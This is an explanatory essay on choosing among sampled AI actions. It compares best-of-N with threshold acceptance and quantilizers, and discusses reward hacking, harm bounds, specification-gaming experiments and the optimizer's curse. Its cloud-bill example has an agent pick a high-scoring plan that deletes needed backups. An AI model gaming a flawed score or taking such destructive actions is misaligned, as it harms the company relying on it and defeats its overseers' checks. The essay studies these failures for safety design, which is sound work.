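# Accepting a good-enough AI action versus picking the top-scored one

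## Two ways to choose among sampled actions

In sample-and-select methods, an AI system generates several candidate actions, has them scored, and acts on one. An action can be a chat reply, a piece of code, a mathematical proof or a plan that the system will carry out. The system can either take the candidate with the highest score or accept any candidate whose score reaches a threshold. The second rule is intuitively appealing for AI safety because scores contain mistakes, and a system that accepts a good-enough action seems less likely to pick a strange, extreme one whose score is mistakenly high.

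### The parts

Both rules choose among candidate actions that the system samples from a proposal distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible actions. A language model is the usual example, since the same prompt yields different answers on different runs, some far more often than others. The distribution could also be a model that imitates a human. An evaluator, which can be a person, model or test, gives each candidate a numerical score. The system needs an evaluator because nobody directly observes an action's true value, meaning how good it really is, at the moment of choice. The selection rule then uses the scores to choose one candidate.

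Let p(a) be the probability that one sample from the proposal distribution is action a, s(a) the score of a, and v(a) its true value. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same setup for language models. There, the true value might be whether a proof passes a proof checker, whether code passes its tests, or how well a reply agrees with human preferences. The evaluator is a reward model, which estimates this value. The designer may have trained it, someone else may have released it, or it may be derived from the language model itself.

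The measure of the evaluator's quality is its mean squared error, the average of (s(a) − v(a))² over actions drawn from the proposal distribution. An evaluator can do well on this measure and still be badly wrong about an action that comes up once in a thousand samples, because such a rare action adds little to the average.

### Taking the highest score

Argmax reranking, which most papers call best-of-N, has three steps:

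1. Draw N actions independently from the proposal distribution.
2. Have the evaluator score each of them.
3. Return the action with the highest score.

The argmax of a function is the input at which the function is largest. The only adjustable parameter is N, the number of sampled actions. When N = 1 there is no selection, and as N grows, the result depends more on the evaluator.

Picking the top-scored of N sampled actions is simple, and Huang and colleagues count it among the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining the model. They note that developers also use it throughout the later stages of training frontier models. On a set of school mathematics problems, they found that accuracy rose with N at first and later fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high. This is reward hacking, in which stronger selection keeps raising the score while the true value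 stalls or falls.

Some proposals for safe AI also use argmax choice. For example, alignment researcher Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent takes the action its human overseer would rate highest.

### Accepting anything above a bar

Threshold acceptance compares each candidate with a fixed bar, τ, where argmax reranking compares the candidates with one another. It comes in two forms. The first draws one action at a time:

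1. Fix the bar τ.
2. Draw one action from the proposal distribution and score it.
3. If the score is at or above τ, return the action and stop.
4. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 2.

The second works on a batch:

1. Fix the bar τ.
2. Draw N actions from the proposal distribution and score them all.
3. Discard every action that scores below τ.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, each with the same chance.

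Either form also needs an instruction for failure, since a loop can exhaust its budget and a batch can contain nothing that passes.

The batch form picks at random among the actions that passed, even though the system has their scores, because taking the highest-scored one would bring back argmax reranking. Under threshold acceptance, a score only determines whether an action clears the threshold τ. An action that scores far above τ is no more likely to be chosen than one just above it, unless the proposal distribution produces it more often.

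The one-at-a-time and batch forms choose actions from the same distribution. Whenever at least one sampled action passes, the chosen action is in effect a random draw from the proposal distribution with all the failing actions removed. The one-at-a-time form can stop after a single sample, while the batch form always generates N samples, though a computer can generate the batch in parallel and may finish sooner.

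How strict a bar is depends on what it is filtering. A score of 80 may be routine for a strong model and nearly out of reach for a weak one. The useful measure of strictness is therefore the acceptance rate, q, the probability that one sampled action clears the bar. (A related rule, the quantilizer, starts from the other end: it fixes q and picks at random from the top fraction q of the proposal distribution, ranked by score.)

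### Simon and satisficing

The idea of stopping at "good enough" is much older than language models. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued against the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, can rank every outcome and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that people do such computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a drastically simpler model in which an outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the dividing line is what psychologists call an aspiration level.

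Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything above it as satisfactory. He raised the objection that a rational seller would surely prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, though both are satisfactory. One of his replies was that the seller may never face the two offers together. If offers arrive in sequence and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before the next comes in, the natural rule is to take the first satisfactory offer. Another reply was that extra money may matter less and less, so a scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, is a fair approximation of what the seller wants.

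Simon also thought that the aspiration level moves. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Accepting a good-enough option can take far less effort than finding the best one. Simon tried the approach on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line without checking whether a better one existed. He needed to examine fewer than 100 variations, while a full search over sixteen moves would have covered about 10²⁴.

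Simon's 1955 paper did not name the rule. He introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in a follow-up article in *Psychological Review* about a simple organism that survives on such a rule, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) recount in *Satisficing*. They reduce his basic model to three steps: set an aspiration level; search until an option meets it; if none does within a fixed period, adjust the level and search again. Apart from the adjustable level, this is the one-at-a-time form of threshold acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines satisficing more simply, as going through the options until one meets or exceeds a preset level.

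Simon's explanation for why people satisfice differs from the safety argument for having AI systems do it. He wrote in 1957 that people "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The safety argument for accepting a good-enough action concerns systems that may have wits and computing power to spare, but whose designers hold them back because they do not trust the score. Evidence that satisficing serves people well therefore does not necessarily apply to AI. Even for people, Artinger and colleagues find that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the options and probabilities are known, though it can do better when nobody can work out the best option.

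The second difference concerns which satisfactory option gets chosen, which Simon's rule leaves open. He admitted that a chess player's move would be very hard to predict, because no theory predicts the order in which the player examines the alternatives. This problem doesn't arise with a house seller, because the market delivers offers in a definite order. For an AI system that samples its actions, the proposal distribution supplies the options as the market does for the seller, so threshold acceptance is much more definite than satisficing in general.

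The words "satisficer" and "maximizer" make the same distinction between whole agents. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected score or utility. A satisficer accepts any option that it expects to reach a set level, and the definition doesn't specify which acceptable option it takes. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds is therefore still a satisficer, even if its search happens to turn up drastic plans first.

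### Rules that mix the two

Recent work on language models often combines a threshold with maximization. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea directly. Its hypothesis is that beyond a certain point, a higher score on an attribute such as harmlessness makes little difference to the people reading the answers, so its method maximizes the primary objective and only requires secondary ones to reach a threshold. Elsewhere in machine learning, an engineer might maximize a classifier's accuracy while only requiring its running time and false alarm rate to stay within set limits.

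Another mixture uses a threshold to decide when to stop sampling. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) splits a budget of N samples into L loops of n samples each. After each loop, the system checks the best response so far against the threshold and stops if it passes. If no loop produces a passing response, the system either returns the best one it found or abstains. Simon described nearly the same procedure in 1955, for a seller who receives several offers at once and accepts the highest if it exceeds the acceptance price.

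The two pure rules are the extreme cases of this scheme. With a fixed threshold and one sample per loop, it is one-at-a-time threshold acceptance. With a single loop of N samples, it is best-of-N with a check at the end. In between, the threshold determines when the search ends, and the argmax determines which action is returned. A threshold somewhere in a system is therefore weak evidence that the system has stopped favoring the highest score.

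Much of this work uses an acceptance threshold to save computation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes a fixed threshold as the standard stopping rule in existing adaptive best-of-N methods, and its own variant adjusts the threshold according to how long the first batch took. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) warns that no single score works as a threshold for every prompt, because the scale of the scores varies dramatically between prompts, so it uses a percentile of the score distribution as its benchmark. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* is only partly concerned with saving computation. It has a fast setting with a fixed threshold and a cautious one that adjusts the threshold as samples accumulate, since each additional sample is another chance to accept a bad response by mistake.

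### The cloud-bill example

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its cloud bill, the monthly charge for the servers and storage it rents. The agent samples plans from its proposal distribution, and an evaluator scores each plan from 0 to 100. The plans fall into three kinds:

| Kind of plan | Share of sampled plans | Score | What the plan really does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor tidying | 90% | 40 | Saves little, harms nothing |
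| Sound savings, such as shrinking oversized servers | 9.9% | 80 | Saves a good deal, harms nothing |
| Deleting backups | 0.1% | 95 | Saves the most, destroys data the company needs |

The evaluator ranks the first two kinds of plan correctly. Its only error is that it doesn't account for the company's need for the backups, so it scores a plan to delete them as a large saving with no downside. The example works even if the agent isn't trying to do harm, as long as it occasionally proposes the bad plan.

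A selection rule's effect on such a mixture depends on how much it changes each action's probability. The density ratio measures this change for a single action. It is the probability that the rule chooses the action, divided by p(a), the probability that a single sample is that action. A ratio of 1 means that selection leaves the action's probability unchanged, and a ratio of 50 means that the rule makes the action fifty times as likely. Optimization pressure is how far the rule as a whole moves choices away from the proposal distribution and toward high scores.

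Whether a bar limits optimization pressure is a separate question from whether the actions that clear it are safe. In the cloud bill example, the backup plan clears any bar that the sound plans clear, however gentle the selection. A bar set above 80 would let through only the backup plan, though the rule would still be to accept any plan that is good enough.

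## How strongly each rule favors high scores

Evaluators use different scales, so a five-point gap can be large for one and trivial for another. Ranks give a common scale, so we describe each action by its score quantile, u, which is the share of the proposal distribution that scores below it. An action at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of the actions the system might have sampled. We assume for now that scores are continuous, so two samples never tie. Without selection, u is then uniform between 0 and 1, with a density of 1 and a mean of 0.5, because by definition a tenth of all samples fall in the top tenth and a hundredth in the top hundredth.

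A selection rule reshapes that flat density. The new density at u is the density ratio of the actions found there.

### Threshold acceptance

A bar with acceptance rate q passes only the actions with quantiles above 1 − q. The rule treats all passing actions alike and its density must integrate to 1, so the density is 1/q on the top fraction q and 0 below it. In the cloud-bill example, a bar of 80 passes the sound plans and the backup-deleting plan. Together these make up 10% of samples, so each becomes ten times as likely.

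The mean quantile is the midpoint of the range from 1 − q to 1, which is 1 − q/2. Each sample passes with probability q, so sampling one at a time until one passes takes 1/q samples on average.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far a rule shifts the whole distribution. It is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the actions the rule chooses. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and it grows as the rule concentrates on actions that the proposal distribution seldom produces. Under threshold acceptance, every chosen action has the same density ratio, 1/q, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q).

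Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive these results for language models in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, where they call the rule "rewind-and-repeat". They report the mean quantile as a win rate, the chance that the chosen answer outscores a fresh sample, with a tie counting as half a win. They also show how to estimate the KL divergence when q is unknown. If the system accepts on its Mth try, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals ln(1/q) on average, so an operator can estimate it from the number of samples each run took.

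A short calculation shows why the one-at-a-time and batch forms choose from the same distribution. For the one-at-a-time form to return a passing action a on try k, the first k − 1 samples must fail, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹, and the next must be a, which has probability p(a). Adding this up over all k gives

p(a) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = p(a)/q.

In the batch form, each sample that passes is action a with probability p(a)/q, whatever the other samples are. The rule picks one of the passing samples at random, so the result is also a with probability p(a)/q. Both calculations assume independent samples, so they don't apply to an agent that revises each plan after reading why the last one failed, because its distribution shifts between samples. The batch form also has a (1 − q)ᴺ chance of finding nothing that passes.

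### Best-of-N

The highest of N quantiles is below u only if all N of them are, which has probability uᴺ. Differentiating gives the density, N·uᴺ⁻¹. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same formula in a more general setting. The density rises smoothly to N at the top quantile and stays above zero for every u above 0. With N = 10, an action at the median becomes about fifty times less likely, whereas a bar that accepts only the top tenth would rule it out.

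Averaging u over this density gives a mean quantile of N/(N + 1). Beirami and colleagues explain this intuitively. If we draw N + 1 samples and compare the best of the first N with the last one, the best overall is equally likely to be any of the N + 1 samples, so it is among the first N with probability N/(N + 1).

For the KL divergence, the logarithm of the density ratio is ln N + (N − 1)·ln u. Under best-of-N the average of ln u is −1/N, so the KL divergence is

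ln N − (N − 1)/N = ln N − 1 + 1/N.

Many papers took this formula to be exact for language models. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound when the same answer can come up twice. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Drawing more samples can raise the better answer's probability from one half to at most 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions under which the formula is exact, chiefly that scores are continuous. For long, open-ended answers, the formula is a good approximation when N is modest, because any particular answer is rare. For a question like "What is the capital of France?" it can be far off. Threshold acceptance avoids this problem because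 every passing action has a density ratio of 1/q whether or not scores tie.

Best-of-N favors high scores much less strongly than a maximizer that searches every possible action. The maximizer puts all its probability on one action a, so that action's density ratio is 1/p(a), which may be in the billions if the proposal distribution almost never produces a. Best-of-N can only return one of its N samples.

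### The comparison at equal cost

Since threshold acceptance uses 1/q samples on average, setting q = 1/N makes the two rules equally expensive.

| Rule | Average samples | Mean quantile | KL divergence | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold acceptance, q = 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | 10 |
| Threshold acceptance, q = 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 4.61 | 100 |
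| Best-of-100 | 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 | 100 |

The threshold rule favors high scores more strongly than best-of-N by both averages in the table, and the two rules tie on the largest density ratio. The averages differ because best-of-10 has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of drawing no samples from the top tenth, in which case it returns the best of what it drew. The threshold rule samples one at a time until it gets something from the top tenth.

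The result also holds under two measures other than KL divergence. Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of actions, is 0.90 for a bar with q = 0.1 and, by Mroueh's formula, 0.70 for best-of-10. If scores follow a bell curve, the accepted action averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean at q = 0.1, against 1.54 for best-of-10.

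Best-of-10 always draws ten samples, while the threshold rule often stops after two or three but needs more than twenty in about one run in eight. An operator would notice this variation, which the averages don't show.

Beirami and colleagues seem to contradict the table because they compare the rules at the same KL divergence, where best-of-N gets the higher win rate. For example, a bar that matches best-of-10's KL divergence of 1.40 has an acceptance rate of about 0.25 and a mean quantile of 0.877, below best-of-10's 0.909, but it needs only about four samples. They conclude that best-of-N is better for staying close to the original model, and that the threshold rule raises scores more for a given amount of compute.

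The threshold rule's selection pressure depends only on q, not on the number of samples. If the bar passes one sample in ten, the accepted action has a mean quantile of 0.95 and a largest density ratio of 10, whether the system is allowed a thousand samples or a million. Extra samples only make it less likely that the system finds no acceptable action. Under best-of-N, each extra sample increases the pressure. By N = 27, best-of-N selects harder than the one-in-ten bar on every measure in the table, and at N = 1,000 its mean quantile is 0.999, its KL divergence 5.91 and its largest density ratio 1,000.

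As N grows in best-of-N, the largest density ratio rises much faster than the average score. Mroueh proved that the average gain in score is at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations when the scores' tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. For best-of-N, this limits the gain to about 1.7 standard deviations at N = 10 and about 5 at N = 1,000,000, while the largest density ratio goes from 10 to 1,000,000. Someone who watches only the average score would therefore see modest, flattening gains while the rule became far better at finding very rare, top-scored actions.

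With a fixed bar, more computing power doesn't increase the pressure toward high scores. A designer who raises the bar in response to more computing power loses that protection.

### Taylor's bound on harm

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proved what a cap on the density ratio guarantees. She studied the quantilizer, which with continuous scores is the same as threshold acceptance with the threshold at quantile 1 − q. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing.

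Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or positive. Nobody needs to know what c is. The proof has three steps:

1. A quantilizer chooses action a with probability at most p(a)/q.
2. Since harm is never negative, the contribution of a to the quantilizer's expected harm is at most p(a)·c(a)/q.
3. Adding up over all actions, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of one sample from the proposal distribution.

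A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of a proposal distribution causes at most 10 times the expected harm of sampling from that distribution directly, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. If the distribution imitates a careful person who would do something catastrophic once in a million choices, the top-1% quantilizer would do so at most once in ten thousand.

The argument is attractive because it holds however wrong the evaluator is, even if the errors are malicious. It requires only a proposal distribution whose expected harm is still acceptable when multiplied by 1/q. But it covers only one decision at a time, so it may not bound harm that depends on a combination of decisions.

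The same step works for best-of-N. An action can be picked only if it appears among the N samples, which has probability at most N·p(a). Replacing 1/q with N therefore bounds the expected harm at N times that of the proposal distribution. When N = 1/q, the two rules draw the same number of samples on average and have the same guarantee. For example, as long as N stays fixed at 10, best-of-10 has the same bound as a bar that passes one sample in ten.

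Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score among all rules whose expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the proposal distribution for every possible harm function.

The quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule that meets the guarantee. If a rule gave some action more than 1/q times its probability under the proposal distribution, p(a), an adversary could place all the harm on that action and break the guarantee. So every rule on the list gives each action a probability of at most p(a)/q. The quantilizer gives the best action as much probability as this cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which maximizes the expected score. Best-of-N with N = 1/q also satisfies the cap, but it puts some probability on actions below the top fraction, so its mean quantile in the table is lower.

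That result depends on several conditions. The guarantee has to hold for every harm function, so the result applies to a designer who knows nothing about where the harm lies. One who knows, say, that only plans touching the backups are dangerous can do better by screening for them. Harm must be non-negative, and "best" refers to the expected score, not the true value. If the designer caps the KL divergence instead of the largest density ratio, the best rule is a smooth one, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its score. Beirami and colleagues found in small examples that best-of-N comes very close to the optimum under a KL cap. But because the KL divergence is an average, it can stay small while one very rare action becomes thousands of times more likely, whereas a cap on the density ratio limits how much more likely any action can become.

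LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems a little pessimistic for systems that sample from a language model, since a designer can estimate the score cutoff from a few thousand scored samples. The difficult part is obtaining a trustworthy proposal distribution.

### Carey's study: when the bound fails

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the assumption that harm is never negative. It splits true value into the explicit reward, which is the score, and an implicit reward, which is everything the score leaves out. The proposal distribution consists of human demonstrations of the task. Carey assumes that the demonstrators are decent teachers, meaning that the implicit reward of their actions averages at least −k for some small number k. Which rule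 guarantees the highest true value in the worst case depends on how large the implicit reward can be.

- **Hidden gains have a ceiling.** Actions can be much worse than they score, but not much better. If the ceiling is zero, this is Taylor's case, and a quantilizer guarantees its expected score minus k/q. No other rule has a better guarantee.
- **Hidden losses have a floor, and hidden gains are unlimited.** The best guarantee comes either from taking the top-scored action or from plain imitation of the demonstrations, depending on the numbers. A quantilizer falls between the two and does worse than the better one.
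- **Neither has a limit.** Only imitation guarantees anything.

Unlimited hidden gains are so damaging because they can cancel out large hidden losses on average, until selecting for high scores removes the gains. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions are 100 points better than they score and the other half are 100 points worse. The average hidden value is zero, so the demonstrations look adequate. But if the bad half happens to score slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks a bad action every time and loses 100 points. MIRI's announcement mentions this weakness too, saying that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

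In a companion post, *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey argued that the case without limits is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because even ordinary actions can have complicated effects far downstream. He thought the ceiling might hold for some narrower tasks, but said he was unsure which. Doing a modest factor better than a human would have to be enough, and the human would have to convey everything important through either the score or the demonstrations. Even then, quantilizing is better than imitation only if selection raises the score by more than it raises the penalty k/q.

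Carey then tried the idea on three simulated control tasks, each with a reward that doesn't quite match what the designer wants:

| Task | What the agent optimized | What the designer wanted | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reach the goal quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a simulated walking robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
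| Video Pinball | In-game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Bounced the ball between two bumpers indefinitely |

The demonstrations were recordings of people playing, with 901 runs for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by the flawed reward, kept the top fraction and trained a small neural network to copy them. The imitation baseline copied all the recordings. The optimizers were standard reinforcement-learning agents, trained by trial and error on the flawed reward.

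The quantilizers beat the optimizers in all three tasks but did much less well against imitation. In Hopper, copying the top 1% of recordings was substantially better than copying all of them, though milder selection made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's abstract overstates the results when it says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, since imitation was one of the baselines.

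The theory didn't predict the pattern either. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the bound applies, because trapping the ball can only subtract from the true score. The quantilizer won clearly in Hopper, where it had no guarantee. Carey points out that his quantilizers saw only a sample of demonstrations and copied the selected ones imperfectly, and the theorem doesn't account for either problem. The small sample alone could explain some of the disappointing results, since the top tenth of 380 pinball games is only 38 games to learn from.

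This early study of small agents in simple games tests a learned imitation of the top demonstrations, whereas sample-and-select systems draw from a model and filter the results. It is decent evidence that maximizing a badly specified reward leads to bad behavior, and that staying near human behavior avoids the worst of it. It is much weaker evidence that selecting the top fraction improves on simply copying people. Any test of threshold acceptance also needs a comparison with the proposal distribution without selection, because beating a maximizer of a broken reward is a low standard.

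### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer on a short leash?

One critic dismissed quantilizers by arguing that a q-quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a perfect optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. People who worry about AI have long considered restricting what a powerful system can output, but MIRI's researchers were not satisfied with that as a safety measure. The critic reasoned that if quantilizing amounts to the same restriction, it is also inadequate.

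The equivalence has two halves. Write q as 2⁻ⁿ, so that log₂(1/q) = n.

*An optimizer with n bits can match the quantilizer.* A pseudorandom generator can produce a fixed, numbered list of samples from the proposal distribution. About one in 2ⁿ samples belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so one almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. Naming its position takes about n bits and describing the list takes a fixed number more, so an optimizer with that many bits can name an action as good as the quantilizer's.

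*A quantilizer can match an optimizer limited to strategies that n bits or fewer can describe.* There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ such strategies. Suppose the proposal distribution favors short descriptions enough to give each of them a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, where c is a constant. The strategy the optimizer picks then makes up at least that share of the distribution, so a quantilizer that draws from the top-scoring 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of the distribution will always pick something that scores at least as well.

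Threshold acceptance has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) nats, or log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the fraction of samples that pass. A threshold that passes one sample in ten applies 3.3 bits of selection, and one that passes one in a million applies about 20.

The constants matter more than the critic acknowledges. An extra c bits of overhead make the bar 2ᶜ times stricter, so ten bits turn a one-in-ten bar into roughly a one-in-ten-thousand bar. When selection is mild, the overhead is much larger than the quantity the argument is about, so the equivalence is informative only when q is already tiny.

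In the first half of the equivalence, an optimizer picks the best entry from a random list of 2ⁿ samples. This is best-of-N with N = 2ⁿ, so it obeys the harm bound with a factor of N. Even a perfect optimizer restricted to this list is no more dangerous than the bound allows, provided the list comes from a safe proposal distribution.

The second half is the more serious concern, and it depends on the assumption about the proposal distribution. That assumption holds for a distribution over computer programs that favors short ones, but it need not hold for a model that imitates a person. "Write a program that seizes every computer you can reach" is a short description, but a careful person might carry it out less than once in a trillion choices. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then do it less than once in ten billion choices, however short the instruction is. An optimizer free to choose any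 short output could choose it every time.

So the objection fails against a quantilizer whose proposal distribution makes dangerous actions rare, but it does show that a small amount of selection isn't safe for every distribution. Twenty bits of selection are enough to find the worst plan in a million if that plan has the highest score.

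## What evaluator mistakes do under each rule

An action can score high because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, so selecting for high scores picks overrated actions along with good ones. The proportion of each depends on which actions the evaluator misjudges and on the selection rule.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when each of an evaluator's estimates is unbiased, choosing the highest one introduces a bias, so the evaluator tends to overrate the option it picks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with errors that are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

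Threshold acceptance has the same problem. With the same errors and a threshold that one estimate in three clears, the accepted estimate averages 1.09. This is worse than the 0.85 for best-of-three because, for the same average number of estimates, a threshold selects more strongly for high scores than best-of-N does.

Despite the curse, the top-scored action is still the best bet if the errors are equally large for every action and unrelated to its true value, because a higher score then usually means a better action. The action is just less good than its score suggests. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which starts from what such options are usually worth and moves only part of the way toward the action's score. When values and errors both follow bell curves, the right fraction is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If half of the variance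 in scores is error, an action that scores 20 points above average is probably about 10 points better than average. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-N picks the same action with or without it.

The ranking does change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose all plans are truly worth zero, but the evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 1 for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar plan is then more than a hundred times as likely as a familiar one to score above 3. Both rules would pick mostly unfamiliar plans, only because their scores are noisier. Shrinking noisier scores more would correct for this, but the designer has to know which scores are noisy.

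### True value at each score quantile

To compare the rules, we need the mean true value of the actions at each score quantile u. Call it v(u). A selection rule sees only scores, so evaluator errors affect its average result only through v(u). The expected true value of the chosen action is the average of v(u), weighted by the density that the rule puts on each quantile:

- **Best-of-N:** the integral of v(u) × N·uᴺ⁻¹ over u from 0 to 1.
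- **Threshold acceptance:** the integral of v(u) over u from 1 − q to 1, divided by q.

As N grows, best-of-N almost always picks an action with a score quantile close to 1, and its expected true value tends to v(1), the mean true value of the very highest-scored actions. If v(u) rises all the way to the top, more samples always help. If it rises for most of its length but drops sharply in the last thousandth, best-of-N does well until N is large enough that it often picks actions from that thousandth. More generally, if v(u) changes direction at most once, so does the expected true value as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists the four possible patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

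Accepting any action above a fixed bar gives the average of v(u) over the top fraction q, and drawing more samples doesn't change that average. It still includes the bad thousandth, but with a weight of only 0.001/q. But raising the bar shrinks q, and as q approaches zero the average tends to v(1), the same limit best-of-N approaches as N grows.

### The cloud-bill example, worked through

In the cloud-bill example, the agent samples minor tidying (90%, score 40), sound savings (9.9%, score 80) and deleting the backups (0.1%, score 95). Best-of-N picks the harmful plan, deleting the backups, whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ. It picks a nearly useless tidying plan when all N samples are tidying, which happens with probability 0.9ᴺ.

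Suppose the true value of minor tidying is $1,000, the true value of sound savings is $10,000, and losing the backups costs the company $500,000 overall.

| Rule | Minor tidying | Sound savings | Deleting backups | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | $1,400 |
| Best-of-10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | $1,800 |
| Best-of-100 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% | −$38,600 |
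| Best-of-1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | −$312,000 |
| Bar at 70 | 0% | 99% | 1% | $4,900 |
| Bar at 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −$500,000 |

With the bar at 70, 10% of sampled plans pass, including the 0.1% that are harmful, so the accepted plan is harmful 1% of the time. Best-of-10 has almost the same risk and draws the same number of samples on average, but about a third of the time it returns a plan that achieves little, which never happens with the bar at 70.

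Tuning N doesn't close the gap here. Best-of-N has its highest expected value, about $2,200, at N = 6. With fewer samples it too often finds nothing better than tidying, and with more it too often finds the backup plan.

The two rules differ most when computing power gets cheaper. Under best-of-N, going from 10 samples to 1,000 raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 63%, while the average score of the chosen plans rises from about 66 to about 89. Under the good-enough rule with a bar of 70, the chance of disaster stays at 1% even with a budget of 1,000 samples.

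Setting the bar at 90 is worse than any row of best-of-N, because only the backup plan clears it. Threshold acceptance helps in this example only because whoever set the bar put it between 40 and 80 and wasn't misled by the plans that score 95.

If losing the backups cost more than $890,000, even the bar at 70 would do worse on average than carrying out the first plan the agent sampled. The bar makes the harmful plan ten times as likely as it was in the proposal distribution, and with a loss that large, the added risk outweighs the extra savings.

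### How many accepted actions are bad

Many evaluators, such as software test suites, only report pass or fail. The two rules are then almost the same. If any samples pass, best-of-N has to break the tie among them, and if it does so at random, it matches the batch form of threshold acceptance exactly. The rules differ only when every sample fails.

With a pass/fail evaluator, three numbers determine how many accepted actions are bad:

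- g, the share of proposed actions that are good
- t, the chance that a good action passes
- f, the chance that a bad action passes

A proposed action is good and passes with probability g·t, and it is bad and passes with probability (1 − g)·f. So the share of bad actions among those accepted is

(1 − g)·f / [g·t + (1 − g)·f].

Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of good actions and 1% of bad ones. If 20% of proposals are good, 4.3% of the actions it passes are bad (0.008/0.188). If only 0.1% of proposals are good, 91.7% of the actions it passes are bad (0.00999/0.01089). The evaluator's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are 999 bad proposals for each good one, so passing even 1% of them lets through far more bad actions than good ones. Medical screening for a rare disease has the same problem, because most positive results come from healthy people.

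The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. This is the central point that *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes about systems that resample until a test passes. Resampling can't lower the probability that a wrong answer passes, so that probability limits accuracy no matter how much computing is used.

They also found that when wrong accepted answers counted against the system, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and results got worse after that. The number of attempts matters here, even though it isn't in the formula, because the formula applies to a single task and real workloads mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose that half of the tasks have g = 20% and the other half have g = 0.1%, with the same evaluator as before. If the system gives up after 10 attempts, it accepts a right answer on about 42% of tasks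 and a wrong one on about 7%. If it gives up after 1,000, it accepts a right answer on about 52% and a wrong one on about 48%. The extra attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where nearly everything that passes is wrong. So a fixed bar keeps the selection pressure constant on each task, but a bigger budget can make the whole system less reliable by turning failures to answer into wrong answers.

Results on mathematics problems are consistent with this. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with grading by hand. The gap between them persisted at every number of samples tested, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks, where we expect g to be lower.

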